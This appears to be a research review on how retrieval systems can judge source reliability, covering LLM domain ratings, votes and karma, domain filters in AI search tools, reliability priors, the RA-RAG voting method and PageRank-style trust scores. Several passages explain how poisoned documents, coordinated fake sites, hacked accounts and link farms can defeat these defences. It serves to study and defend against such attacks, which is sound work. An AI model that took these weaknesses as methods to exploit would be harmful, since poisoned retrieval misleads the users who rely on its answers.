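A language model can rate thousands of domains in an afternoon, including ones that no human has reviewed. In an updated version of their study, which tests models from 2024, Yang and Menczer gave nine models only a domain name and asked for a score between 0 and 1. On the 3,077 sites that all nine rated, the models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.79 with each other but only 0.50 with human experts' rankings. Agreement between models is evidently a poor guide to accuracy here, probably because they learned from much of the same text.

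Some errors came from confusing one organization with another, as when five of the nine models mistook aldf.com, the American Lyme Disease Foundation's site, for the Animal Legal Defense Fund's. Larger models more often declined to rate unfamiliar sites, while smaller ones more often made up a rating. Refusals are better for curation, but they leave the developer without scores for obscure sites, where a rating would be most useful.

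In *Decoding AI Judgment*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) gave three models the homepage text of 2,302 news sites. The models rated as unreliable 85–97% of the sites that NewsGuard considers unreliable, but GPT-4o mini also gave that rating to 33% of the sites NewsGuard considers reliable. This is a content check applied to a whole site, and it shares the weakness of other content checks, since the models associated reliability with a neutral tone, which a dishonest site can copy. A homepage also doesn't show whether an outlet corrects its mistakes.

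The best results come from a small test in which Wenzel Neves and colleagues had three models rate 47 US and German outlets by name. The models' credibility ratings correlated with Media Bias/Fact Check's at 0.80–0.93. But two of the models sometimes mentioned Media Bias/Fact Check in their explanations. They may have been recalling its published ratings from their training data, in which case the correlations reflect memory more than judgement. The test is also weak evidence of how well models would judge sites that nobody has rated.

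These studies also disagree about political bias. Loru and colleagues found that, among outlets NewsGuard had rated reliable, models were much more likely to mark right-leaning ones as unreliable. Yang and Menczer found a liberal bias in all nine models they tested. Wenzel Neves and colleagues suggest that models may look left-leaning only because they follow experts, whose ratings are closer to the views of the left. That can't be the whole explanation, because the other two studies measured bias as a departure from the experts' ratings. All of the models are now old, and newer ones might do better, but a developer would have to test them for political bias before using their ratings.

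A model could also write a short profile of an outlet instead of giving it a score. Schlichtkrull (2024), in *Generating Media Background Checks for Automated Source Critical Reasoning*, collected 6,709 such profiles from Media Bias/Fact Check and found that they helped both people and models. But the test on models covered only 20 claims, according to *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025).

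Writing new profiles of outlets is much harder than using existing ones. *MEDIAREF* (Nichols, Schlichtkrull and Ousidhoum, 2026) provides a public store of 21,921 web documents about 200 outlets, so researchers can test models without paying for a search engine. It splits Media Bias/Fact Check's profiles into single facts and counts how many of them the model's own profiles support. No model reached 30%. With access to the store, GPT-5 mini recalled 27.8% of the facts, up from 24.8% without it, and got 5.5% wrong. The profiles therefore omitted many more facts than they got wrong, but an omission can matter a lot, for example when the missing fact is that the outlet has failed several fact checks.

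### Votes and karma

Votes cover far more material than any rater could. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, alone has about 36 million answers, and each can have a score. A post's score on such sites is roughly its up-votes minus its down-votes. Users also earn points from votes on what they write, called reputation on Stack Overflow and karma on Reddit. Votes can therefore be used to rate individual posts and authors, which domain ratings can't do.

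One problem with votes is that earlier ones can influence later ones. Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor tested this on a large news-discussion site between December 2010 and May 2011. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep*, they randomly gave 4,049 new comments an up-vote and 1,942 a down-vote, and left 95,290 alone. Because the assignment was random, the comments in all three groups were of the same quality on average. An artificial up-vote made the next vote 32% more likely to be positive and raised the comment's final score by 25% on average.

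Down-votes had no such lasting effect. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that some users followed a negative vote while others corrected it, and the two responses cancelled out. MIT News reports that herding occurred in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT or general news. A vote count may be a better guide to programming advice than to political comment, even if no one fakes votes.

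A post's position on the page matters too, because more people read the top answer. Liu, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms*, try to separate quality from both effects using the order in which votes arrived. Their model of a single vote is

Pr[up-vote] = sigmoid( q + λR + νL + β / (1 + D) )

Here q is the quality of the answer, R the share of its earlier votes that were positive, L its relative length and D its place on the page, with 1 at the top. The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability. Fitting the model to a site's voting history gives λ, the strength of herding, and β, the advantage of a high position. Suppose β is 2, and 73% of voters would approve of an answer in first place. In fourth place, the last term falls from 1 to 0.4, and 60% would approve of the same answer. If two answers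 have three up-votes each, the method gives a higher quality estimate to the one that received them lower on the page.

Liu and colleagues applied this to 120 communities on Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow, and their new rankings matched GPT-4o's judgements of quality better than the sites' own rankings did. But they used GPT-4o because nobody knew the true quality of the answers. The method may well recover what voters would think of an answer under fair conditions, but removing the bias won't help if voters can't tell whether the answer is correct.

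### When voters can't see the fault

Security code is a good test of whether reputation tracks accuracy, because a program can run correctly and still be easy to break into. For *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?* (2019), Fischer, Wang and colleagues collected Stack Overflow answers about security in the programming language Java. They selected code that appeared in more than one place and labelled it secure or insecure by fixed rules, such as whether it used a broken encryption method. Of 1,429 answers, 644 (45%) contained insecure code.

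The average score was 14 for insecure answers and 5 for secure ones, but a test that compares ranks, and so isn't skewed by a few very popular answers, found no significant difference (p = 0.97). This suggests that votes carried almost no information about security. The same was true of the tick that a questioner gives to the answer they accept, since 239 of 536 accepted answers were insecure, again 45%.

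Authors' reputation was a slightly better guide to whether an answer was secure than Fischer and colleagues allow. They found that 71 of 208 answers (34%) from "trusted users", who have at least 20,000 points, were insecure, and they conclude that reputation fails as a guide. But their totals imply a rate of 47% for everyone else. (Elsewhere the paper gives a smaller count for trusted users of 26 out of 72, or 36%.) A developer choosing between two otherwise equal answers should therefore probably prefer the trusted user's. Still, about a third of trusted users' answers were insecure, which is too many to rely on them, and most of these users had presumably earned their points on other subjects.

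Insecure answers often won votes because they solved the questioner's immediate problem. For example, when a program won't connect to a server because it can't verify the server's identity, turning off verification makes the error disappear. Fischer and colleagues found 32 copies of code that did this, and questioners had accepted 13 of them. Only one answer included a warning from its author, and commenters pointed out the danger on another six. Such repetition is also a problem for text filters, because any defence that counts agreeing passages would treat the 32 copies as strong support.

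Old answers also keep their votes after the facts change. An accepted answer from 2011 recommended DES, an encryption method now considered insecure. No answer offered a secure alternative until 2013, which gave the first answer a two-year head start in collecting votes.

These results cover one language and one subject, where faults are unusually hard to see. Voters do better when faults are visible. *GBM Returns the Best Prediction Performance among Regression Approaches* (2025) measured errors in Stack Overflow code more generally, and found that accepted answers tended to be of higher quality and that better code attracted more attention. So votes are a reasonable signal of whether a recipe tastes good or a command works, because voters can try it, but a poor signal of whether a supplement prevents cancer.

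### Selecting web pages by karma

*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford et al., 2019) describes how OpenAI used Reddit votes to select text for WebText, the dataset it built to train its language model GPT-2. OpenAI collected the pages linked in Reddit posts with at least 3 karma, which left about 8 million documents after cleaning. WebText was training data rather than a retrieval corpus, but OpenAI faced the same choice between reputation and content, and it let Reddit users' votes decide what to include without its staff having to read the pages.

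Three karma is a low threshold, and Radford and colleagues took it as a sign that people had found a link interesting, educational or merely funny, not as a test of whether its content was true. The votes came from Reddit's users, who at the time were disproportionately young men.

Gururangan and colleagues later examined whose writing this kind of filter favours, in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022). For GPT-3, OpenAI had trained a text classifier to prefer pages that resembled WebText, books and Wikipedia. The researchers rebuilt it and ran it on articles from US high-school newspapers. It gave higher scores to articles from larger schools and from wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas. It did not reliably separate factual news sources from unreliable ones. The classifier had turned a signal about sources into a content filter, and it kept the preferences of the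 people who produced that signal.

### Measuring moderation

Moderators can remove a false post that voters like, so moderation quality is worth measuring separately from votes. A developer could track the share of posts that moderators remove, how long removal takes, or the number of moderators per thousand posts. To measure how clear a community's rules are, the developer could ask several people to apply them to the same posts and check how often they agree.

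Each of these numbers is ambiguous. A 20% removal rate may mean that a community has strict moderators or a serious spam problem, and a 1% rate may mean that it is very clean or nearly abandoned. A large team of moderators may do less than one moderator with good software. Clear rules may also have nothing to do with truth, since a forum could define "off-topic" precisely and still allow any medical claim.

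Correction speed is particularly easy to misjudge if unfixed problems are left out. *An Empirical Study of Java Code Improvements* (2025) cites research on Stack Overflow comments that point out bugs or outdated advice. Authors or editors addressed 55.3% of these comments within 24 hours, but 36.5% were still unaddressed after a year. A developer who counted only the problems fixed within the year would find that 87% were fixed within a day, and the site would look extremely well maintained. The same research found that votes did little to bring the unfixed problems to readers' attention.

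These figures measure how quickly people repair known faults. They don't show whether a fast community has fewer false statements than a slow one, since the worst errors may have gone unnoticed. The Reddit research by Corsi and others, which found more moderation by members in highly institutionalised communities, doesn't show this either. To test it properly, researchers would need to have experts check a random sample of the posts that remain in each community, then compare the error rates with the moderation figures. Without such results, using moderation quality as a measure of accuracy is a guess, which is plausible for spam and abuse, since moderators can recognise them on sight, but weaker for medical or technical claims.

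### Good outlets and bad articles

A reputable outlet can publish a bad article. Health Feedback, a network of scientists who check health news, assessed the ten most popular health articles of 2018, and Nieman Lab reports that three received very low ratings. Two were on obscure sites, but the third was a book extract in The Guardian, which scores 0.75 on Lin and colleagues' list. Poor sites can also carry good articles, because they often reprint stories from good news agencies.

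Accurate articles can mislead as well. In *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* (2024), Allen, Watts and Rand studied 13,206 links about vaccines. They used experiments to estimate how much each link would reduce people's willingness to get a COVID-19 vaccine, and combined this with how many people saw it. Stories that fact-checkers had flagged as false did more harm per view, but far more people saw unflagged sceptical stories, and the total effect of these was 46 times as large. One of the most viewed was a Chicago Tribune report that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after a vaccination. The report was accurate, but its headline suggested that the vaccine had caused the death, which nobody had established.

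Source ratings would not have stopped that story, since the Chicago Tribune has a combined score of 0.87. Checking each claim would not have stopped it either, because the error is in what readers conclude from the story. A language model could make the same mistake if it summarised the story as evidence about vaccine safety.

Even where errors are plain, a domain's average can point the wrong way. Take an invented newspaper that publishes 900 general news stories a month, of which 1% contain a serious error, and 100 health stories, of which 20% do. Its overall error rate is

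(900 × 0.01 + 100 × 0.20) ÷ 1,000 = 2.9%

A newspaper can have a lower average error rate than a small medical site and still be less accurate on health. If the medical site has an error rate of 5% on everything and the newspaper's health stories are wrong four times as often, a rating by domain will still put the newspaper first, and a retriever given a health question will fetch the newspaper's health stories. The average error rate applies to an article picked at random, but a retriever picks articles that are relevant to the question.

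Separate ratings for each subject would fix this, but they would require much more checking. A rater who checks 20 of the newspaper's stories at random will see about two on health, and there is a 64% chance that both are accurate. To learn that the health desk is unreliable, the rater has to sample its stories specifically, and then do the same for every other desk at every other outlet.

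## How does a system turn reputation into a choice of documents?

The simplest way for a system to use source ratings is to keep a list of sites to allow or block, which needs only a yes or no for each source. A system can also multiply each document's relevance score by its source's rating, so that it can still choose a document from a poorly rated source if the document is relevant enough. Or it can take a vote among sources on the answer, giving more weight to those with better ratings.

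### Lists of sites

AI companies now let developers filter their web-search tools' results by domain. OpenAI accepts up to 100 allowed domains or up to 100 blocked ones, and each entry also covers the domain's subdomains. Its documentation includes sample code for a search about how doctors use the drug semaglutide to treat diabetes. The code allows only PubMed (an index of medical papers), ClinicalTrials.gov, and the sites of the World Health Organization, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the US Food and Drug Administration. It also blocks Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia, which the list of allowed domains already excludes.

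Anthropic's *Server tools* allows a request to include an allowlist or a blocklist, but not both. An entry can also include a path, the part of a web address after the domain, which helps with sites that are too big to rate as a whole. For example, a developer could allow a single Reddit community, because all its pages share a path. This doesn't work for a YouTube channel, because a video's address doesn't normally include the channel's name. In the separate tool that opens web pages, an entry with a path never matches anything, so a developer who blocks a forum by its path blocks it only in search results.

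Google Cloud's *Grounding with Google Search* describes a list of domains to exclude but no allowlist. Developers who connect Google's models to Exa, an outside search engine, can use both kinds of list, according to Google Cloud's *Grounding with Exa web search*.

An attacker can get around any blocklist by registering a new domain, which takes minutes. An allowlist keeps the new domain out by default, but it also keeps out every good site the developer didn't think of. A list of 100 entries may be long enough for a medical allowlist but not for a blocklist of unreliable news sites, since Lin and colleagues' list of rated news sites has 11,520 domains. Anthropic gives no maximum number of entries, but its *Web search tool* warns that a search can fail if the list is too long.

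Developers should also check that a filter works. In *Web_search filters.blocked_domains appears to be ignored in some cases*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer reported blocked domains among the sources in 13 of 213 tests. Someone who replied couldn't reproduce the problem, and it didn't recur in a few later runs by the developer, so this is weak evidence of a fault. OpenAI's tool can return every address the model consulted, which makes the check easy.

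A list can also be used to favor some sites without excluding the rest. OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT* says users can limit research to the sites they choose, or have ChatGPT give those sites more weight while it searches the rest of the web. It doesn't specify how much more weight those sites get.

A developer who has numerical ratings can turn them into a list of allowed sources by setting a minimum score. Alwasiak and colleagues' system kept the three most relevant documents from domains that scored at least 0.7 on Lin and colleagues' list. This threshold admits the Chicago Tribune and The Guardian but excludes Common Dreams and Fox News. When too few documents passed, the system apparently used any relevant ones it had found, so the threshold would not have kept out low-rated sources when highly rated ones were scarce.

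The system used these documents to write reports on how far readers should trust 30 news articles. Human assessors scored the reports on how well they covered the important points, and the average was about 0.08 and the best 0.31. The researchers submitted no version without the threshold, so these low scores don't show whether the threshold helped. They also found that re-sorting documents by relevance alone raised the average rating of the domains at the top, even though the re-sorting program had no access to the ratings. Choosing documents by relevance can evidently also favor reputable domains, at least for questions about the news.

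### Multiplying relevance by reliability

A reliability prior avoids a sharp cut-off by multiplying each document's relevance score by a weight for its type of source. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon set the prior at 0.95 for peer-reviewed work, 0.90 for government pages, 0.75 for established news, 0.70 for reports by organisations, 0.50 for blogs, 0.40 for user-generated text, 0.35 for unknown sources and 0.30 for AI-generated text. They chose these numbers by judgement and did not fit them to data. A journal article with a relevance of 0.60 would score 0.57 and outrank a forum post with a relevance of 0.90, which would score 0.36. But if the system mislabelled the post as a government page, the post would score 0.81 and outrank the article.

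The gaps between these priors are large enough to override relevance. To outrank a peer-reviewed article, a forum post has to be about 2.4 times as similar to the question. A post with a similarity of 0.90 would rank below an article with a similarity of 0.38, which might be about a different drug. The system reduces this risk by applying the priors only to the 15 most similar documents, from which it keeps five. In a large collection, an article that is barely on topic is unlikely to be among the 15.

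Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon's trial, from July 2026, used 120 health documents, including ten that the researchers had written to be misleading and had honestly labelled as user-generated or AI-generated. They asked ten questions, two on each of five topics such as vaccine safety and drug interactions, and kept five documents for each question. With similarity alone, 48% of the documents kept were relevant (a measure known as precision at five). With the priors, this rose to 72%, and the top document was relevant every time.

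The priors were much less effective at keeping out misleading documents, which filled 16 of the 50 places in the results without the priors (0.32) and 14 with them (0.28). The number per question fell from two to one for four questions and stayed the same for four others. It rose from one to two for one question on cancer screening and one on how well treatments work.

A penalty can help a misleading document if it lowers competing documents' scores more. Suppose a misleading forum post has a similarity of 0.70 and an honest AI-generated page has 0.80. If the priors reduce these scores to 0.28 for the post and 0.24 for the page, the post moves ahead. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon suggest that something like this happened in the two questions that got worse. The remaining misleading documents were probably retrieved because such a small collection had few well-sourced documents close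 to each question.

The increase in precision is also poor evidence of protection against poisoning. With the priors, at least one question reached a precision of 1.00, yet every question in the poisoning test still had a misleading document among its five retrieved documents. So the researchers must either have measured precision without the misleading documents or have counted some of them as relevant because they were on topic. Precision probably rose because the relevant documents in this collection came mostly from reputable sources. If relevance and reputation had been unrelated, the priors would have promoted irrelevant documents about as often as relevant ones. The trial also tested only retrieval, so it can't show whether a model would have written better answers.

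When the researchers instead gave misleading documents the labels of more reliable sources, the system was less able to demote them. The researchers acknowledge that results from ten questions are exploratory, but a drop from 16 documents to 14 is small even for a pilot.

The exact priors may matter less than the gap between the highest and the lowest. On four of the questions, priors spanning a range of 0.25 raised precision only from 0.50 to 0.55, while the original range of 0.65 and a wider one of 0.89 both raised it to 0.80. A small error, such as giving blogs 0.55 instead of 0.50, would probably do little harm, though four questions are a very small sample.

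A system can also adjust its priors as it runs. In another version, the researchers raised the prior for a type of source when it supplied the kind of document they expected, and were ready to lower it when it supplied a misleading one. After ten questions, the prior for government pages had risen from 0.90 to 0.995. The priors for user-generated and AI-generated text had not changed, so the researchers evidently never applied the penalty for misleading documents. The feedback came from their own answer key, which a working system wouldn't have. This method could also be unfair, because a type of source that never reaches the top five gets no feedback, so a prior that is wrongly low will stay low.

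### Letting sources vote

All of these methods need someone to supply the ratings. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) presents RA-RAG, a system that instead estimates the ratings by checking sources against each other. A source can be a news site or a single social-media account. RA-RAG keeps each source's documents separate and has the model answer each question once per source.

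When a source has nothing relevant, the model is supposed to reply that it doesn't know, but models sometimes answer from memory instead. Given irrelevant passages, Llama-3-8B answered 26% of trivia questions correctly, which would give a source credit for knowledge that came from the model. RA-RAG therefore uses a second model to check whether the passages support each answer, which cut the figure to 4%. RA-RAG then groups answers that mean the same thing.

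To estimate reliability, RA-RAG needs test questions but not the answers to them. At first every source has a weight of 1, so the first round is a plain majority vote. In each round, the answer with the most weight behind it wins, and the system calculates each source's reliability as

w = answers that match the winner ÷ answers given

"Don't know" doesn't count as an answer. The system then converts w into a voting weight,

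v = Nw − 1

where N is the number of sources, and holds the vote again with the new weights. It repeats this until the weights settle.

The subtraction removes the credit a source would get by guessing. N sources can give at most N different answers. A source that picks one of N answers at random matches the winning answer 1/N of the time, so its weight is N × 1/N − 1 = 0. A source that does worse than chance gets a negative weight, so its vote counts against the answer it supports.

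One of the test questions asked when season 8 of the television series *Shameless* would return. The correct answer was November 2017. Of six sources, three had no answer, two said 2018 and one said 2017. With N = 6, the votes were:

| Answer | Estimated reliability of each source | Weight of each source | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2018 | 0.26, 0.32 | 0.56, 0.92 | 1.48 |
| November 2017 | 0.89 | 4.34 | 4.34 |

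A majority vote would have picked 2018 by two to one. The weighted vote picked 2017 because the one source that gave that answer had been right far more often on other questions.

Hwang and colleagues tested the method on artificial sources, which they filled with accurate and false documents written by a language model. Each source had documents on about 60% of the questions. Good sources were accurate 90% of the time and bad ones 10%. The researchers used 200 questions to estimate reliability and 1,400 others to test the answers. These are the percentages of questions from Natural Questions that Llama-3-8B answered correctly with nine sources:

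| Method | 1 bad source | 4 bad | 5 bad | 7 bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RAG | 61 | 46 | 41 | 29 |
| RobustRAG | 68 | 46 | 37 | 20 |
| Majority vote of sources | 74 | 63 | 56 | 33 |
| RA-RAG | 74 | 70 | 67 | 56 |

Without any documents, the model answered 25% of questions correctly. RA-RAG scored within one percentage point of a version given each source's true reliability. With one bad source, RA-RAG did no better than a majority vote, so estimating the reliability weights is worthwhile only if there may be several bad sources.

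### When most sources make the same mistake

RA-RAG begins with a majority vote, but it still works with seven bad sources out of nine because the bad sources in its tests rarely agreed. For each question, the researchers prepared nine wrong answers, and each bad source picked one at random. Two bad sources would therefore give the same answer only one time in nine, while accurate sources always agreed. Honest mistakes may sometimes be scattered like this, but a coordinated attack won't be. In PoisonedRAG, for example, all the texts planted for a question support the same wrong answer.

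Suppose instead that seven of nine sources repeat the same errors on every test question, and the other two are always right. The false answer wins the first round by seven votes to two. The seven sources then have w = 1 and a weight of 9 × 1 − 1 = 8 each, while the two accurate ones have w = 0 and a weight of −1. In the second round, the false answer wins by 56 to −2. Further rounds don't change the weights, so RA-RAG ends up favoring the false answer more strongly than a simple majority vote would.

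This can happen without an attacker, because RA-RAG counts every site that repeats an agency report or a health myth as an independent source. An attacker could also cause it deliberately, because seven websites are cheap to set up.

The sources don't all have to start with the same weight, though. If the two accurate sources had started with a weight of 4 each because experts trusted them, they would have won the first round by 8 to 7 and ended up with the high weights. Even a rough outside rating could protect the method from a false majority, if it favours the right sources.

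A source that lies about only one subject is harder to detect. A supplement company's site might be right about vitamins, anatomy and every other subject in the test questions, but make a false claim about its own product. Its estimated reliability would be close to 1, so the system would give the false claim almost the maximum weight. The remedy, as with a newspaper whose health desk is bad, is to test each source on the subject of the query.

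### Asking only a few sources

Asking every source about every question soon becomes expensive. RA-RAG instead starts with the source it has rated most reliable and works down the list. It skips any source with nothing relevant and stops when it has four answers. In a simulation with 1,000 sources and GPT-4o-mini, this had the following effect:

| | All 1,000 sources | First four relevant sources |
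|---|---|---|
| Model calls per question | 1,000 | 8.66 |
| Cost per question | $0.096 | $0.00083 |
| Correct answers | 78.0% | 76.8% |

Cutting the cost by 99% is well worth losing about one percentage point of accuracy. With just five sources, however, the average number of calls fell only from 5 to 4.87.

A system must check that its sources are relevant to the question. When the researchers always used the four most reliable sources, whether or not they covered the question, accuracy was only 68.9%. A fixed allowlist of a few excellent sites has the same problem, because those sites won't cover every question.

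The saving would probably be smaller on the real web. Each simulated source covered 60% of the questions, so the system found four with an answer almost at once. If each source covered 1% of the questions, which would still be a lot for most websites, the system would have to try several hundred to find four. A test of relevance that takes less computation, such as a search of each site's index, could reduce that number.

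Estimating the reliability of 1,000 sources took 14.8 hours on one graphics processor, nearly all of it spent generating and checking answers. The work is easy to split between machines, and a developer has to do it only once per update. A source keeps its old weight until the next update, and Hwang and colleagues warn that someone could hack a reliable account and publish many false claims before then.

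### A test on two politicians and an X account

Hwang and colleagues also tested their method on claims by real people, whom they don't name. They collected claims by two politicians that PolitiFact, a US fact-checking site, had judged true or false. They added 244 posts from a breaking-news account on X and fact-checked these themselves. For each claim, GPT-4o-mini read the top 20 results from Google News and decided whether the claim was true.

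| Source | Claims | Share actually true | Estimated share | Claims judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politician A | 388 | 16.5% | 17.5% | 94.9% |
| Politician B | 104 | 60.6% | 53.9% | 93.2% |
| X account | 244 | 73.8% | 66.0% | 79.5% |

All three estimates are close enough to put the sources in the right order. The judgements of single claims are impressive for Politician B, but less so for the X account, where labelling every post true would have been correct 73.8% of the time. News results may also have included PolitiFact's own verdicts on the politicians, which would have made those claims much easier to judge.

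Hwang and colleagues attribute the X account's lower accuracy to a shortage of other sources on very recent events. When an account is the first to report true news, no other source can confirm it yet, so cross-checking may rate the account lower for being early. The researchers say that specialised subjects are also difficult because there are few other sources to compare.

They also resampled the same claims to create versions of each source that were between 10% and 90% true. For the X account, the estimates had a correlation of 0.99 with the true shares. But if the method accepts a fixed proportion of true posts and a smaller fixed proportion of false ones, its estimate will rise in a straight line with the share of true posts, so the correlation would be almost perfect even if every estimate were far too low.

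### Is an estimated reputation still a reputation?

RA-RAG combines judging a source with judging a text. When it answers a question, it weights each statement by its source, so the same sentence about *Shameless* gets a weight of 4.34 from one source and 0.56 from another. But it sets those weights by comparing the content of what each source has published with what others say, without using anyone's opinion of the source. Google researchers had earlier rated websites on a similar principle, which they called Knowledge-Based Trust.

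Hwang and colleagues consider this an advantage. They argue that reputation "does not necessarily reflect actual reliability" and that obscure sources may have no reputation to use. Both points are right. The insecure answers that Stack Overflow's users accepted illustrate the first, and a hospital missing from a list of news ratings illustrates the second. But RA-RAG also uses a substitute for actual reliability. It measures agreement with other sources, which is a good substitute only when those sources make their mistakes independently.

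Reputation can still affect the result through the choice of those other sources. In the test on real people, GPT-4o-mini compared each claim with results from Google News, and Google had already decided which publishers to include and how to rank them. That selection may explain much of the method's success. If the same method had compared the politicians' claims with posts from their own supporters, it could have rated both politicians very reliable.

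## What happened when search engines ranked pages by reputation?

Search engines have ranked pages partly by reputation since the late 1990s, and people have tried to fake that reputation for almost as long. Google began by counting links between pages. After spammers learned to manufacture links, researchers tried starting from sites that people had checked by hand, and later checking the facts on each site. Google has also written rules against misusing another site's reputation.

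### Links as votes

PageRank, which Larry Page, Sergey Brin and two colleagues described in 1998, counts a link to a page as a vote for it. Votes from pages with high scores count for more. Spammers could easily manipulate the words on their own pages, for instance by adding thousands of keywords in invisible text. Links looked safer because they usually had to come from someone else. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, give the formula as

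r(p) = α · Σ r(q) / ω(q) + (1 − α) / N

The sum covers every page q that links to page p. ω(q) is the number of pages that q links to, N is the number of pages on the web, and α is usually 0.85. Each page therefore divides 85% of its score equally among the pages it links to, and every page also gets the same small amount. Because the scores depend on each other, the search engine repeats the calculation until the scores settle.

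In a web of four pages, a new clinic links to a hospital, and the hospital links to a patients' forum. The forum links back to the hospital and also to a pill shop, whose owner posted that link. No page links to the clinic, so its score is just the starting amount, 0.15 ÷ 4 = 0.0375. The forum has a score of 0.151 and two links, so it passes 0.85 × 0.151 ÷ 2 = 0.064 to the shop, bringing the shop's score to 0.102.

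Now suppose the shop's owner sets up a link farm of four empty pages that all link to the shop. Each page has its own starting amount and passes 85% of it to the shop.

| Page | PageRank | PageRank after the shop adds four pages |
|---|---|---|
| New clinic | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Hospital | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Patients' forum | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Pill shop | 0.10 | 0.11 |

The other scores halve because the web now has eight pages, but the order matters, and the shop has moved from third to first. If the shop also links back to its four pages, the score it gives them returns to it, and its own score reaches 0.41. Adding these pages and links costs the owner almost nothing.

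### Starting from pages that people have checked

TrustRank, the method Gyöngyi and colleagues proposed, changes one term of the formula. Only seeds, which are pages a person has checked, receive a starting amount, and all other pages get their score only through links. If the hospital is the only seed, it scores 0.23, the forum 0.20, the shop 0.08 and the clinic 0. The four farm pages also score 0, so their links add nothing to the shop's score.

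The method relies on good pages rarely linking to bad ones. Spammers get around this by posting links on unmoderated message boards, or by publishing something useful, such as a copy of a software manual, and hiding links to their spam in it. In the example, if the shop links back to its four pages, the trust it received from the forum's one link circulates among them, and the shop's score rises from 0.08 to 0.31, above the hospital's. Without the forum's link, the shop would score 0 however many pages its owner added.

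For a test on the real web, Gyöngyi and colleagues took all the pages that the search engine AltaVista had indexed as of August 2003 and grouped them into 31 million sites. They looked for seeds by running PageRank backwards, which favours sites whose links lead to many others. Many of the top sites were spam, so the researchers dropped any that no major web directory listed. They then inspected 1,250 sites by hand and kept 178, each run by an identifiable body such as a government, a university or a company.

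To measure the results, the researchers sorted the sites by PageRank into 20 bands, each with 5% of the total score, and drew 50 sites from each band. They could use 748 of these 1,000 sites, and 135 of the 748 were spam. In the second-highest band, almost 20% of the usable sites were spam. When the researchers sorted the sites by TrustRank instead, using 178 seeds, the top five bands contained virtually no spam. Spam sites from the second PageRank band fell by seven bands on average, while good sites mostly kept their places.

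TrustRank was much less useful further down its ranking. If a cut-off had admitted the top ten bands, 86% of the admitted sites would have been good, compared with 82% of the whole sample. The same cut-off would have excluded 45% of the good sites. More than 13 million sites had no incoming links, so TrustRank could not separate the good ones from the bad.

The test also left out some of the hardest cases. It excluded 22 sites that hosted personal pages, because each site had too many authors for a single label, and 43 sites that the researchers couldn't assess, mainly East Asian ones without an English translation. A system that depends on human checkers will tend to miss good sites in languages the checkers can't read.

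### Scoring sites by their facts

Neither PageRank nor TrustRank checks whether a page is true. *Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015) describes an attempt at Google to rate sites by the share of their facts that are correct. Sixteen programs extracted facts from web pages in a fixed form, such as (Barack Obama, nationality, USA). The method gives every source an accuracy A, the probability that a value it states is correct. It assumes that the source is equally likely to state any of n possible wrong values, so each has probability (1 − A)/n.

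At first every source has an accuracy of 0.8. The method uses these accuracies to estimate which facts are true, re-estimates each source's accuracy from its facts, and repeats both steps. Suppose four pages give Obama's nationality as USA and two give it as Kenya, with n = 10. The odds of USA against Kenya are then

(nA ÷ (1 − A))⁴⁻² = 40² = 1,600 to 1

A majority of two pages justifies such confidence only if the pages make their mistakes independently. Hwang and colleagues' RA-RAG has the same weakness. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that some sites copy from others, and that nobody had yet detected copying across billions of sources.

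A second difficulty is that the extraction programs introduce far more errors than the pages contain. In the researchers' example, five programs read eight pages and produce 12 readings of "USA" and 12 of "Kenya", although four pages say USA, two say Kenya and two don't mention his nationality. The method therefore estimates the reliability of each program too. It can then discount many of the Kenya readings because they come from two programs whose readings often conflict with those of the better ones.

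By July 2014 the programs had extracted 2.8 billion facts from more than 2 billion pages. A site needed at least five facts that the programs had probably read correctly to get a reliable score. Even with Google's resources, only 5.6 million of the 26 million sites, about one in five, had enough.

Dong and colleagues found almost no relation between a site's factual score and its PageRank across 2,000 randomly chosen sites. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for factual accuracy. The researchers also hand-checked 100 of the sites with factual scores above 0.9 and judged 85 trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

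This is good evidence that links measure popularity rather than accuracy. It is weaker evidence about the pages people usually see, because most randomly chosen sites are obscure and have a very low PageRank. PageRank and accuracy could be more closely related among the well-known sites that compete for the top results.

Most of the 15 sites that failed the manual check did so because their facts were trivial. For example, a site about Hindi films might earn a high score by stating for each film that its language is Hindi. A dishonest site could deliberately fill its pages with correct but trivial facts to gain trust for one false claim. The method also works best for facts with a single right answer, such as a birthplace, and many of the questions people ask AI systems don't have one.

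When the researchers set the sources' starting accuracies by checking the sources against Freebase, a public database of facts, a combined measure of precision and recall rose from 0.44 to 0.69. The true gain is probably smaller, because Freebase also supplied part of the answer key. The result still supports giving RA-RAG some trusted sources to start with.

### Content farms and a standard for quality

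Around 2010, companies called content farms paid writers to produce cheap articles in bulk on whatever people were searching for. The articles were ordinary prose, so filters for gibberish or hidden keywords did not catch them. Google (2023) recalls that it could not reasonably ban all human-written text, so it improved its systems to reward quality. It released the main change, later called Panda, in February 2011. Panda checked content but affected whole sites, and Google warned site owners that poor pages in one part of a site could lower the ranking of the rest.

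Google also employs people to rate its search results according to a long public manual. It uses their ratings to find out whether a change to its ranking system has improved the results. The ratings don't directly change any page's position, which is sensible because a spammer who fools one rater gains nothing directly. A language model can produce, for almost nothing, the kind of page that content farms had to pay writers for. Google now refers publishers who use generative AI to the manual's sections on mass-produced pages and pages made with little effort or originality.

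### Buying and renting a good name

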